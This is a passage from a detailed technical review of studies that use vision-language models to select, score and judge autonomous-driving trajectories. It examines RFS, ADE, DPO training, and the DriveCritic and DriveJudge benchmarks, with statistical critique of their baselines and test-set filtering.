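6. recommend an action from a fixed list;
7. pick one of the twelve trajectories by its image number.

In the paper's example, the car approaches a construction zone. The VLM identifies a white SUV surrounded by traffic cones, predicts that it will move very slowly, flags workers and a narrowing lane, and recommends maintaining speed. This is sensible, but the printed example omits the seventh step. Describing roadworks correctly is also easier than distinguishing two paths that differ by a metre, which is the kind of spatial judgement Sun and colleagues thought VLMs were too imprecise to make.

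Unlike Waymo's raters, the VLM can't watch the rest of the recording, which puts it at a disadvantage in matching their ratings.

### Four ways to choose from the twelve

The test used the 479 validation scenes of WOD-E2E. Raters had chosen their three trajectories from another model's candidates and had not seen the planner's twelve, so the test relies on RFS to extend their ratings to the new trajectories. ADE here means the distance to the top-rated trajectory.

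| Trajectory chosen from the twelve | RFS | Five-second ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all twelve, which estimates a random pick | 7.083 | – |
| The one the planner considers most likely | 7.228 | 3.195 m |
| The most central one | 7.292 | – |
| The VLM's pick | 7.297 | 2.946 m |

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues compare the VLM's pick only with the most likely trajectory, and find that the pick's RFS is 0.96% higher and its ADE 7.79% lower. The other two rows come from their table of training results, where they report the untrained planner's score in several ways.

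Always choosing the central trajectory is a better baseline than choosing at random. It requires no camera images or VLM, and it scores within 0.005 of the VLM's pick. A random pick would score about 0.21 lower than either. The VLM therefore seems to choose better than chance, but it does no better than the central-trajectory rule on the paper's primary measure of human preference. The rule probably works because it avoids the extreme candidates and because a middle path is often close enough to one of the rated trajectories to earn its score.

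The ADE result is more favourable to the VLM, but its baseline is also uncertain. The paper gives the original planner's ADE as 3.195 metres in one table and 3.112 in another, without explaining the difference. The first figure is for the most likely trajectory. If the second is for the central one, the VLM's pick is 5.3% closer to the raters' favourite than the simple rule's pick, which would be the paper's best evidence that the VLM's judgement adds something.

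### Why ADE fell while RFS barely moved

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues attribute the small gain in RFS to the trust regions, inside which a closer match improves ADE but not RFS. This can't be the whole explanation, because many of the planner's trajectories were probably outside the regions. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the RFS of several planners on the validation scenes beside a percentage labelled TR, apparently the share of predictions inside a trust region. AutoVLA has an RFS of 6.74 and a TR of 46%, and ReCogDrive has 7.40 and 58%. Interpolating between these gives a TR of about 55% for a planner with an RFS of 7.23, so a better pick could raise the score in nearly half of the scenes. The choice among the twelve also affects RFS, since the central trajectory scores 0.21 higher than a random one.

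The minimum score of 4 may also have hidden some of the improvement. If the VLM sometimes replaced a trajectory that was 20 metres off with one that was 10 metres off, RFS would not reflect the change, even though avoiding the planner's largest errors is useful.

The averages also don't show how many scenes improved. Suppose that in nine of the 479 scenes, the planner's most likely trajectory stays still while the raters' favourite drives off at 5 metres per second, which puts the two about 13 metres apart on ADE. If the VLM picked a trajectory close to the favourite in those nine scenes and the planner's most likely trajectory in all the others, average ADE would fall by 0.25 metres, as it did in the test. If the RFS of those nine scenes rose from 4 to 7.7, average RFS would rise by 0.07, which also matches. The real results surely include gains in some scenes and losses in others, but the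 published averages don't rule out that 2% of the scenes produced the whole effect.

### Whether a gain of 0.07 is distinguishable from noise

The paper gives no confidence intervals. Whether the gain over the most likely trajectory could be chance depends on how much the difference between the two picks varies from scene to scene:

| Assumed standard deviation of the difference | Standard error over 479 scenes | 95% confidence interval for the gain | Scenes needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
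|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.02 to 0.11 | 410 |
| 1.0 | 0.046 | −0.02 to 0.16 | 1,640 |
| 1.5 | 0.069 | −0.07 to 0.20 | 3,700 |
| 2.0 | 0.091 | −0.11 to 0.25 | 6,600 |

The gain is distinguishable from zero only if the standard deviation is below about 0.77. The standard deviation would be 0.63 if the two picks' scores differed by 2 points in a tenth of the scenes, 1.0 if they differed by 2 points in a quarter, and 2.1 if they differed by 3 points in half. With twelve candidates, the scores seem more likely to differ in a quarter of the scenes than in a tenth, so the gain is probably not distinguishable from zero. The VLM's lead of 0.21 over a random pick would be significant at any standard deviation in the table.

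These intervals are slightly too narrow if the researchers averaged RFS in the official way. *SWIFT* (2026), which tests another planner on the same scenes, averages over ten scenario categories, so scenes in small categories count for more. If five categories had 75 scenes each and five had 21, the category average over those 480 scenes would be about as noisy as a plain average over 330.

Adjusting one setting can also change RFS by about 0.07. In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, reducing the influence of Alpamayo's written reasoning to a quarter of its normal strength lowered RFS by 0.09 on 358 validation scenes. The paper's method, which adjusts that strength at every step, raised RFS by 0.07.

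### Agreement, the best available trajectory and image order

The paper also doesn't report how often the VLM and a rater would choose the same trajectory, which most readers would expect from the word "proxy". Measuring this on the planner's twelve trajectories would take new human labels, and random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. Without new labels, the researchers could show the VLM the three trajectories that raters had already scored in each scene and count how often it picked the top one. Random guessing would then be right about a third of the time, and with 479 scenes the standard error would be at most 2.3 percentage points. This test would give an agreement rate, though the raters' favourite may be unusually easy to spot among those three.

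Without the score of the best of the twelve trajectories, it is also hard to tell whether the VLM or the planner limits the result. If always choosing the best trajectory would give an average RFS of 7.5, the VLM achieved about half of the possible improvement over a random pick, and a better judge could add little. If it would give 8.5, the VLM achieved 15% of the possible improvement. Ren and colleagues report the equivalent figure for their scorer, as the ADE of the closest of their 133 candidates.

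Adding candidates can raise the best available score but lower the selected score, because the scorer also has more chances to choose wrongly. *DriveTTO* (2026) measures both scores with PDMS for six planners. Enlarging the pool raised the best available PDMS in all six cases, but it lowered the PDMS of the trajectory that a single scorer selected.

The VLM answers with an image number, and the paper doesn't describe how the researchers ordered the images or whether a different order changed the answer. If they arranged the candidates from left to right, a VLM that tends to choose images near the middle would often choose the central trajectory, and its choices would appear to reflect good judgement. Shuffling the images and repeating the test would show whether this happened.

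### Direct preference optimisation

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues used the VLM's picks to train the planner with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for learning from pairs in which one option is preferred to the other. The older approach, RLHF, first trains a reward model to predict people's preferences and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023) showed that a language model can learn from the comparisons directly. The same mathematics applies to any model that can compute the probability of its own output, including this planner.

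The derivation starts from the aim of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward $r$ without moving far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away. The model that strikes the best balance gives a trajectory $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

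$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

$Z$ is very hard to compute, because it is a sum over every possible trajectory. But it is the same for all trajectories in a scene, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z$ cancels. For a preferred trajectory $w$ and a rejected trajectory $l$, this leaves the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

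Training adjusts $\pi$ to make this loss small.

In the truck scene, suppose the VLM prefers passing to waiting, while the reference planner gives passing a probability of 10% and waiting 20%. The planner in training starts as a copy of the reference, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If an update changes the probabilities to 15% and 16%, the loss with $\beta=1$ falls to 0.43. It falls even though waiting is still slightly more likely, because the loss measures how far the planner has moved from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues show that pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each update.

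The loss depends only on the two ratios, so it can also fall when the preferred trajectory becomes less likely, as long as the rejected trajectory's probability drops proportionally more. The lost probability then goes to trajectories that nobody compared.

For each scene, the VLM picks one trajectory out of twelve. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues pair that pick with each of the eleven others and average the eleven losses:

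$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scene}}=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{i=1}^{11}\mathcal{L}(w,l_i)$$

All eleven pairs come from a single decision, because the VLM doesn't rank the trajectories it rejects. If it picks a smooth pass around the truck, a slightly slower pass and a collision with the truck both count as rejected, and the training data don't distinguish between them.

### The training results

The researchers tested the VLM's pairs with and without a more conventional first step, imitation learning on the trajectory that raters scored highest. The table lists the RFS of each trained planner's central trajectory.

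| Training after the initial imitation of recorded drives | RFS | Average RFS of all twelve | Five-second ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 7.08 | 3.11 m or 3.20 m |
| VLM pairs only | 7.44 | 7.37 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 7.86 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation + human pairs | 8.01 | 7.98 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation + VLM's recommended manoeuvre as an input | 8.06 | 8.03 | 2.72 m |
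| Imitation + VLM pairs | 8.16 | 8.07 | 2.88 m |

The abstract reports an 11.94% increase in RFS, which compares the first row with the last. Imitating the raters' favourite trajectories accounted for 0.55 points of the 0.87-point increase, and adding the VLM's pairs accounted for the other 0.32. Without any human ratings, the VLM's pairs added only 0.15 and made ADE about a fifth worse. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues acknowledge that DPO works better as a supplement to imitation than as a replacement for it. However, the paper's opening figure describes the VLM's pairs as replacing human annotation, which is true only of the planner trained without human ratings, which scored 7.44.

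The abstract's 10.01% reduction in ADE starts from the higher of the two baseline figures. From the lower one, the reduction is 7.6%.

A much coarser use of the VLM did nearly as well. In the fifth row, the planner receives only the VLM's recommended manoeuvre, one of eleven labels such as "left lane change", and does the rest itself. On the average of all twelve trajectories, it comes within 0.04 of the planner trained on pairs, and its ADE is lower. Much of the VLM's contribution may therefore come from choosing the manoeuvre rather than comparing individual paths. However, this method requires the VLM to run while the car is driving, whereas the pairs are needed only during training. The result also depended on the labels used. With separate labels for direction and speed, RFS was only 7.87 or 7.88, whether or not the manoeuvre label was included.

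The final score of 8.16 is slightly above the 8.13 that Rowe and colleagues found for the recorded drives on the same validation scenes. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues point out that it isn't comparable with leaderboard scores, because their planner was initially trained on different data and received map and tracking data from proprietary systems.

### Better judgement or more pairs

Planners trained on the VLM's pairs scored 0.15 higher on RFS than planners trained on human pairs. Over 479 scenes, that gap is distinguishable from zero if the scene-by-scene differences have a standard deviation below about 1.7, so it is better supported than the 0.07 gap in the selection test. But the paper reports only one result for each kind of training, and retraining with a different random seed might change the scores by a similar amount.

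Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that the VLM supplies more diverse and informative examples of what not to do, because it yields eleven comparisons per scene, while human ratings yield three and can be noisy. But the number of comparisons exaggerates the difference. Choosing one trajectory from twelve conveys about 3.6 bits of information ($\log_2 12$), and ranking three conveys about 2.6 ($\log_2 6$). By that measure, the VLM provides around 40% more information per scene, rather than almost four times as much.

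The two sets of pairs also push the planner in different ways. Raters' scores produce three pairs: best over middle, best over worst, and middle over worst. At the start of DPO training, all pairs have equal influence, so the upward and downward pushes on the middle trajectory cancel, leaving a push towards the best trajectory and away from the worst. The planner had already learned to imitate the best one, so the human pairs probably added little except the push away from the worst. The VLM's pairs favoured a trajectory that the planner hadn't been specifically trained to imitate.

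The VLM's and the raters' trajectories also came from different models. Rafailov and colleagues recommend comparing outputs of the reference model itself, and the VLM's pairs do this because all twelve trajectories are the planner's own. The raters compared three trajectories from another model. If one of those three veers onto the pavement in a way this planner never would, the planner gains little from learning to avoid it.

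Preference pairs made from a model's own output can help even when no judge looks at the scene. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) uses the recorded drives a traffic model was trained on to derive preferences between its samples, without new human labels. Training on these pairs made a one-million-parameter model about as realistic as much larger models trained by imitation.

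The human pairs did better on ADE, by 0.21 metres, so RFS and ADE rank the pairs differently. Raters supplied the reference trajectories for both measures, so the VLM's picks would score worse wherever the VLM was right and the raters were wrong. Neither measure could therefore show that the VLM judges driving better than the raters do.

To help separate the effect of the VLM's judgement from that of the data format, the researchers could run an inexpensive experiment in which they train a planner on eleven pairs per scene, with the central trajectory as the winner instead of the VLM's pick. The two choices had almost the same RFS in the selection test. If the resulting planner also reached 8.16, the improvement would be due to the pairs and not to the VLM. To compare the VLM's judgement with that of human raters, the raters would have to choose from the same twelve trajectories.

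### Which scenes supplied the human labels

Every planner in the table that scored above 7.5 learned from human ratings, but the paper doesn't explain where those ratings came from. It describes using 2,037 training and 479 validation examples from WOD-E2E and imitating the highest-rated trajectory "in each example". But Xu, Lin and colleagues say the dataset has ratings only for the validation scenes. Waymo's web page for the dataset, *End-to-End Driving*, likewise lists ratings for one frame in each validation segment and none for the training segments.

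The most likely explanation is that Waymo has unpublished ratings for the training scenes. Five of the six authors work there, and they used other internal data in the study. If so, the comparison is sound, but outsiders can't reproduce it. They could repeat only the training that used VLM pairs alone, and they would still need substitutes for Waymo's planner, map data and tracking data.

The researchers may instead have split the 479 validation scenes between training and testing, as outside teams must. In one experiment, Rowe and colleagues trained on 416 of them and tested on the other 63. As recently as November 2026, *VFlash* (2026) trained its planner with rewards from the validation scenes. With 63 test scenes and a standard deviation of 1 point, the VLM pairs' lead of 0.15 over the human pairs would be only 1.2 standard errors.

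Training and testing on the same 479 ratings would be worse, because the planners could then have learned the answers. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues describe their test annotations as held out, which makes this less likely. The paper could settle the question by stating which scenes had ratings and how many of those scenes the planners trained on.

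## Pairwise tests of model judges against human choices

The test with twelve trajectories checked a VLM's choices only indirectly, through RFS. A more direct test is to show a judge two trajectories and see whether it picks the one a person preferred. Overlapping teams at NVIDIA ran two such tests. Song and colleagues built the DriveCritic pairs and trained a judge on them, and Sun and colleagues later tested a different judge, DriveJudge, on some of the same pairs.

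### Pairs that EPDMS should get wrong

Each of the 5,730 DriveCritic pairs contains the trajectory a trained driver drove in a NAVSIM scene and an alternative from a large fixed set. Song and colleagues chose scenes where the driver scored low on lane keeping or progress, and an alternative that did better on that sub-score. Both trajectories had to be perfect on every other sub-score.

| Type of pair | Human-driven trajectory | Alternative | Training pairs | Test pairs |
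|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane against progress | Leaves the lane centre, progress at least 0.88 | Keeps to the lane, progress at least 0.2 lower | 2,626 (with mirror pairs) | 663 (with mirror pairs) |
| Mirror pairs | Keeps to the lane, progress at most 0.75 | Leaves the lane centre, progress at least 0.2 higher | – | – |
| Progress only | Progress at most 0.75 | Progress at least 0.2 higher | 1,938 | 503 |

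The mirror pairs are there so that a judge can't succeed by always choosing the trajectory that leaves the lane.

Suppose a driver edges around a parked van, is off-centre for three seconds and gets 0.9 for progress. The alternative trajectory keeps to the lane and gets 0.7. EPDMS gives the driver 13.5/16, or 0.84, and the alternative 14.5/16, or 0.91. The trajectory that stays in the lane scores higher unless the other's progress score is more than 0.4 above it.

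In the progress-only pairs, EPDMS always picks the faster trajectory because nothing else differs. Its accuracy on these pairs is therefore the share in which the annotator preferred the faster trajectory.

The version of EPDMS in this test also lacks the official exception for rules that the human driver broke. With that exception, EPDMS would waive lane keeping for both trajectories whenever the driver had left the lane, and the driver's trajectory would then win on progress. Some of the conflict with human judgement therefore comes from this version of EPDMS rather than from rule-based scoring itself.

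### Labels from one author, a fixed rule and GPT-5

The main author, who had more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving, labelled all 1,166 test pairs. The author refined a guideline while labelling, checked the finished labels against it and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. This should make the labels consistent, but Song and colleagues report no check of whether a second person would agree with them, so the human ceiling on agreement is unknown.

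The author preferred the human-driven trajectory in 608 of the 663 lane-against-progress pairs (91.7%) and in 304 of the 503 progress-only pairs (60.4%).

Song and colleagues labeled the lane-against-progress training pairs by their fixed rule that the human-driven trajectory wins, and the progress-only training pairs by GPT-5's choices. Given instructions distilled from the author's guideline, GPT-5 matched the author on 82% of test labels. If that figure refers to the progress-only pairs, and the training pairs resemble the test pairs, the author would have disagreed with about 12% of the training labels.

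With a general prompt and no guideline, GPT-5 matched only 55.2% of the test labels. The 82% and 55.2% figures probably cover different pairs, but the gap suggests that GPT-5 erred more from lacking the author's standard than from misreading the scenes. The 82% may be somewhat inflated, though, because the author refined the guideline on the pairs used to measure it.

### Worked reasoning, then reinforcement learning

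The DriveCritic judge is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM. For each pair it receives:

- a combined image from three front cameras
- overhead maps with the two candidates drawn in separately
- the car's speed, acceleration and route instruction
- both candidates' scores for lane keeping and progress.

It sees a single moment, so it can't tell whether a traffic light is about to change.

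In the first stage of training, the model imitated reasoning that GPT-5 had written for 1,100 pairs after being told the right answers. In lane-against-progress pairs, the right answer was always the human-driven trajectory, so the model was trained to justify the driver's choice even in the roughly 8% of cases where the author would probably have preferred the alternative.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers for each pair, and each answer earned rewards for choosing the labelled trajectory and for following the required format. Training made answers with above-average rewards more likely. When all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that pair, which may be why the order of the stages matters. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy at 46.4%, slightly below the untrained model's 48.0%. Imitation alone raised it to 64.5%, and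 the two stages together raised it to 73.9–76.0%, depending on the algorithm and the rewards.

### Test accuracy and the human driver's choice

Song and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the sample size is enough to calculate them:

| How the trajectory was chosen | Agreement with the author, 1,166 pairs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS, without the exception | 41.4% | 38.6% to 44.3% |
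| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 48.0% | 45.1% to 50.9% |
| OpenAI o3, untrained | 53.3% | 50.4% to 56.1% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 55.2% | 52.3% to 58.0% |
| Supervised classifier (not a VLM) | 64.8% | 62.0% to 67.5% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 73.5% to 78.4% |
| Always the human-driven trajectory | 78.2% | 75.8% to 80.5% |

The intervals assume that the pairs are independent. If several pairs come from the same drive, the true intervals are wider. The baseline figures are also less certain than DriveCritic's, because the project page of Song and colleagues lists different values from the table (46.6% for EPDMS and 60.9% for GPT-5) without explaining the change. DriveCritic has 76.0% in both places and clearly leads the other judges.

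The author preferred the human-driven trajectory in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so a rule that always chose it would have matched 26 more labels than DriveCritic did. That gap could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that DriveCritic is better than the rule.

This comparison is unfair to the judge in that the judge isn't told which trajectory the human drove. Developers need a judge to compare two planners' trajectories, and the rule can't do that because a human drove neither. A judge guessing at random would have scored about 50%, so DriveCritic has learned something from its training.

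It is harder to tell what the model has learned, because it could do well just by recognising human driving. Recorded trajectories may be smoother or fit the road better than alternatives from a fixed set, and the training labels mark them as the correct choice in every lane-against-progress pair.

A judge could also identify the human driver's trajectory in many pairs from the scores in the prompt, without looking at the road. When both candidates keep to the lane, the slower one is always the human's. When one leaves the lane with a progress score below 0.88, the thresholds imply a mirror pair, so the other one is the human's. The supervised classifier also received EPDMS sub-scores and reached only 64.8%, so these clues can't be very easy to use, at least for a model of that kind. Training a small classifier on the four numbers alone would show how well they predict which trajectory is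 the human's.

Accuracy for each type of pair would help too, but Song and colleagues report only the total. A judge that always picked the human's trajectory in the lane-against-progress pairs and guessed at random in the progress-only pairs would score 73.7%. To match DriveCritic's 76.0%, it would need to be right in just 55% of the progress-only pairs, where the driver's choice is a poor guide. DriveCritic may do much better than 55% on those pairs and make some errors on the lane-against-progress pairs.

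EPDMS's choice in the progress-only pairs is known in advance, so its total can be split. It matched the human choice in 199 of those 503 pairs (39.6%), which leaves about 284 matches in the other 663 (43%).

### Letting the VLM choose the rules

DriveJudge doesn't ask the VLM which trajectory is better. The VLM sees four frames of a scene, each with a front camera image and an overhead map, and marks seven rules as useful or questionable for judging the driving there. Ordinary code then computes a score from the useful ones. In the appendix, Sun and colleagues give the full formula:

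$$S=\prod_{m\in\{NC,\,DAC,\,DDC\}}\left(g_m s_m+1-g_m\right)\cdot\frac{\sum_{m} g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_{m} g_m w_m}$$

Here $s_m$ is the trajectory's result on rule $m$, $w_m$ is the rule's weight, and $g_m$ is 1 if the VLM keeps the rule and 0 if it drops it. The sums run over time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort. A dropped rule counts as 1 if it is in the product and is left out of both sums if it is in the average.

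In the scene with the delivery truck, the passing car got 0.5 for driving direction and 0 for lane keeping, and the waiting car can get 0 for progress. Suppose the weights are 5 for time to collision and progress and 2 for lane keeping and comfort. (*Driving on Registers*, a planner paper, lists 2 as the weight of comfort in PDMS, which also has a single comfort rule.)

| Rules the VLM drops | Passing | Waiting |
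|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Lane keeping | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Driving direction | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Lane keeping and driving direction | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The passing car wins only if the VLM drops the driving-direction rule, whether or not it also drops lane keeping. The VLM therefore has to drop the driving-direction rule if somebody is unloading the truck, and keep it if the truck is queuing at a red light. The arithmetic is exact, but the outcome depends on how the VLM interprets the scene.

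No rule covers traffic lights, although Sun and colleagues' data includes running a red light as an example of unreasonable driving. A car that ran a red light smoothly, in its lane and with nobody nearby, could get the maximum score.

The VLM learned to select rules from clips of human driving that annotators had labelled reasonable or unreasonable. If a reasonable clip scored badly on a rule, the VLM was trained to drop that rule. For an unreasonable clip, it was trained to keep all seven. Annotators were not asked which rules mattered, so the VLM in effect learned to predict whether low scores were excusable. When rules were selected exactly as the training targets specified, the scores matched the annotators' labels 93.8% of the time, after Sun and colleagues had tuned the thresholds for a bad score to maximise that match.

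A second stage of training rewarded the VLM when the resulting scores ranked a DriveCritic training pair as labelled. This raised the smaller, two-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the test pairs from 58.8% to 80.6%.

### The 304 pairs that disappeared

Sun and colleagues tested DriveJudge on 862 of the 1,166 DriveCritic test pairs:

| How the trajectory was chosen | Agreement, 862 pairs | 95% confidence interval |
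|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 56.5% | 53.2% to 59.8% |
| ADE | 70.5% | 67.4% to 73.5% |
| DriveCritic | 76.3% | 73.4% to 79.0% |
| DriveJudge, 2 billion parameters | 80.6% | 77.9% to 83.1% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 82.8% | 80.2% to 85.2% |

Their table lists GPT-5 at 55.20% and the supervised classifier at 64.80%. These figures exactly match those for the original 1,166 pairs, so they were probably copied and don't belong in this comparison. The smaller DriveJudge's 80.6% is the best result from five training configurations, the lowest of which scored 77.6%. The researchers probably compared the configurations on these same pairs, which would make the 80.6% slightly optimistic.

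According to the appendix, Sun and colleagues removed the other 304 pairs by hand because the preference was ambiguous. The ADE row shows that this removal was far from neutral.

ADE measures distance from the recorded drive, so it always picks the human-driven trajectory. Its 70.53% score must therefore be the share of pairs in which the author preferred that trajectory, or 608 of 862. Before the removal, the author preferred it in 912 pairs. If the labels stayed the same, the author had preferred it in all 304 removed pairs.

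The numbers exactly match the original breakdown, in which the author preferred the human-driven trajectory in 608 lane-against-progress pairs and 304 progress-only pairs. The filter almost certainly removed every progress-only pair in which the author preferred the slower trajectory, and no other pairs. Removing ambiguous pairs without regard to their labels would also have removed many in which the author preferred the faster trajectory.

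The EPDMS result fits this explanation. EPDMS gets all 304 of those pairs wrong, so removing them should leave its number of correct answers unchanged at about 483, and it gets 487 right on the filtered set. Its accuracy rises from 41.4% to 56.5% almost entirely because the filtered set has fewer pairs.

In the 199 progress-only pairs that remain, the faster trajectory is always the right answer. The removed pairs are those in which a person thought the car should hold back even though no rule required it. Developers might particularly want a VLM to make that judgement.

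DriveJudge is also poorly suited to making this judgement. If the VLM keeps the progress rule in such a pair, the faster trajectory wins. If it drops the rule, both trajectories get full marks and tie. The slower one can win only if the VLM selects different rules for the two candidates. That may be possible because the images in the published prompt show the trajectory, but selecting rules to suit the scene would normally mean applying the same rules to both candidates.

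DriveJudge matched about 714 labels on the filtered set, and DriveCritic matched about 886 on the full set. To equal DriveCritic on the full set, DriveJudge would have to match the labels for 172 of the 304 removed pairs (57%). This has not been tested, so DriveJudge's 6.5-point lead applies only to the filtered set. DriveCritic seems to have done reasonably well on the removed pairs, since its totals on the two sets imply that it matched the author on about 228 of them (75%). That level of agreement would be surprising if the preferences had been arbitrary.

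The official version of EPDMS is also missing from the comparison. With the exception, it would choose the human's trajectory whenever the driver left the lane, and the faster trajectory in all 199 progress-only pairs. If it also chose the human's trajectory in every mirror pair, it would match 807 of the 862 labels, or 93.6%. On the full set, its agreement would be 69.2%. Like ADE, it would have an advantage over the VLMs because it uses the recording. But the recording is always available in NAVSIM, and the exception is part of the standard EPDMS score.

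The papers also disagree about who labelled the pairs. Sun and colleagues say that GPT-4 produced the labels and humans verified them, while Song and colleagues say that the main author annotated the entire test set and GPT-5 labelled only training pairs. Song and colleagues made the dataset, and their account is more detailed. The difference matters because an annotator who starts from a model's answer tends to keep it, which would favour judges that resemble the model. Xinglong Sun and Jose Alvarez co-wrote both papers, so they should be able to resolve the discrepancy easily.

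### Reasonable and unreasonable clips

The second test of DriveJudge uses single two-second windows of driving rather than pairs. Sun and colleagues searched more than 300,000 driving clips for moments when human drivers scored badly on the rules. Annotators labelled 10,732 of these segments, which the researchers cut into 33,577 windows, 15.3% of them unreasonable. Of the 1,083 windows in the test set, 23.3% are unreasonable.

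A judge that gives each clip a score from 0 to 1 needs a cut-off before anyone can calculate its accuracy, and the choice of cut-off can change the result completely. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this. The curve plots the share of reasonable clips that a judge accepts against the share of unreasonable clips that it wrongly accepts, as the cut-off moves from high to low. The area under it equals

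$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_r n_u}\sum_{i=1}^{n_r}\sum_{j=1}^{n_u}\left(\mathbb{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[s_i=s_j]\right)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores of the $n_r$ reasonable and $n_u$ unreasonable clips, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a judge scores three reasonable clips 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unreasonable clips 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six pairs with one reasonable and one unreasonable clip, only the pair scored 0.6 and 0.7 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. A judge that gives every clip the same score gets an AUC of 50%, however rare the unreasonable clips are.

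| Judge | Accuracy, cut-off 0.7 | Accuracy, cut-off 0.9 | AUC | 95% confidence interval for AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every clip reasonable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 50% | – |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 76.7% | 72.5% | 48.6% | 44.5% to 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1, untrained | 65.7% | 65.3% | 56.6% | 52.7% to 60.5% |
| EPDMS | 66.9% | 44.0% | 57.7% | 53.8% to 61.6% |
| Supervised classifier | 77.0% | 33.5% | 58.4% | 54.5% to 62.3% |
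| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 80.9% | 84.0% | 78.9% | 76.1% to 81.7% |

At the lower cut-off, GPT-5.4 is 11 points more accurate than Gemini, but only as accurate as calling every clip reasonable, presumably because it scored nearly all of them above 0.7. Its AUC is indistinguishable from that of guessing. Gemini is slightly better at telling the two kinds of clip apart.

DriveJudge is clearly better than either, even though the intervals are probably too narrow. They treat the windows as independent, but the full dataset has about three windows per labelled segment. If the windows in each segment counted as a single observation, DriveJudge's interval would be about 74% to 84%, still far above the others.

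It is less clear how much of this lead reflects better judgement of driving. DriveJudge was trained on tens of thousands of windows labelled using the same question, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini received only a prompt. They may have applied a different standard of what counts as reasonable, as GPT-5 apparently did before it was given the guideline for DriveCritic. Sun and colleagues don't report how often two annotators agreed, so it isn't known how well a person would do.

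### From selected scenes to ordinary driving

Both tests select scenes in which rule-based scores are likely to be wrong. This makes the tests efficient for comparing judges on difficult cases, but their percentages don't apply to ordinary driving.

According to *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, the human driver fails the lane-keeping rule in 9,982 of NAVSIM's 103,288 training scenes, or 9.7%. The rate is probably lower in everyday traffic, because NAVSIM's creators filtered the scenes for difficulty. If pairs like DriveCritic's make up a tenth of all comparisons, and EPDMS agrees with raters on 90% of the rest, its overall agreement rate is 85%. A judge that scores 76% on the difficult pairs then does better overall only if it is right on more than 86% of the ordinary ones, which means it must be less than four points worse than EPDMS on those.

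Nobody has published DriveCritic's accuracy on ordinary pairs, and it can't be inferred from its accuracy on the difficult ones. Both trajectories in every DriveCritic pair have perfect scores for collisions and staying on the road, so neither the test set nor the training set contains a crash for the judge to reject. A developer could deal with this by running the collision checks first and using the judge only to compare trajectories that pass. Song and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe the model as a complement to rule-based scores.

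Context may matter less for ranking planners than the difficult pairs suggest. Sun and colleagues scored eight versions of three planners on the standard NAVSIM test with both EPDMS and DriveJudge. DriveJudge scored all eight about 0.06 higher than EPDMS did and ranked them in the same order, except that it swapped third and fourth place, which were 0.001 apart on its scale. Either the scenes where context matters are too rare to affect the averages, or these planners handle them about equally well.

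An AUC of 78.9% implies that DriveJudge would catch about 44% of unreasonable clips at a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of reasonable ones. This assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. On the test set, 57% of the flagged clips would be unreasonable, but that share would fall to about 4% if only 1% of all clips were unreasonable.

### Tests with several raters

Other tests from 2026 have more raters, or more samples, but none seems to combine several independent raters with a VLM choosing between trajectories.

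The survey by Pohl and colleagues has 21 raters and only seven pairs of trajectories. The votes imply that two raters chose the same trajectory about 77% of the time, but the survey's judge is a script. The full script matched 84.9% of votes. Pohl and colleagues also reran it with its criteria in different orders. Ranking by collisions and walkway violations alone matched 72.9% of votes, counting ties as half, and preferring the shorter path matched 38.0%, which is worse than guessing. Putting distance to the target ahead of safety didn't change the full script's result, because the two criteria didn't conflict in any pair. The survey therefore doesn't test the most interesting case, in which the safer trajectory makes less progress.

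*An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) has a better rating procedure. Three researchers in autonomous driving and traffic safety independently scored written answers from 0 to 10, without knowing which model wrote each answer or what score the judge, GLM-4.7, gave it. The judge's scores correlated at 0.80 with the researchers' average score and differed from it by an average of 1.22 points. The answers were about what would happen if something in a traffic scene were different, so the study tests how well the model judges explanations, much like the audit by Huang and colleagues.

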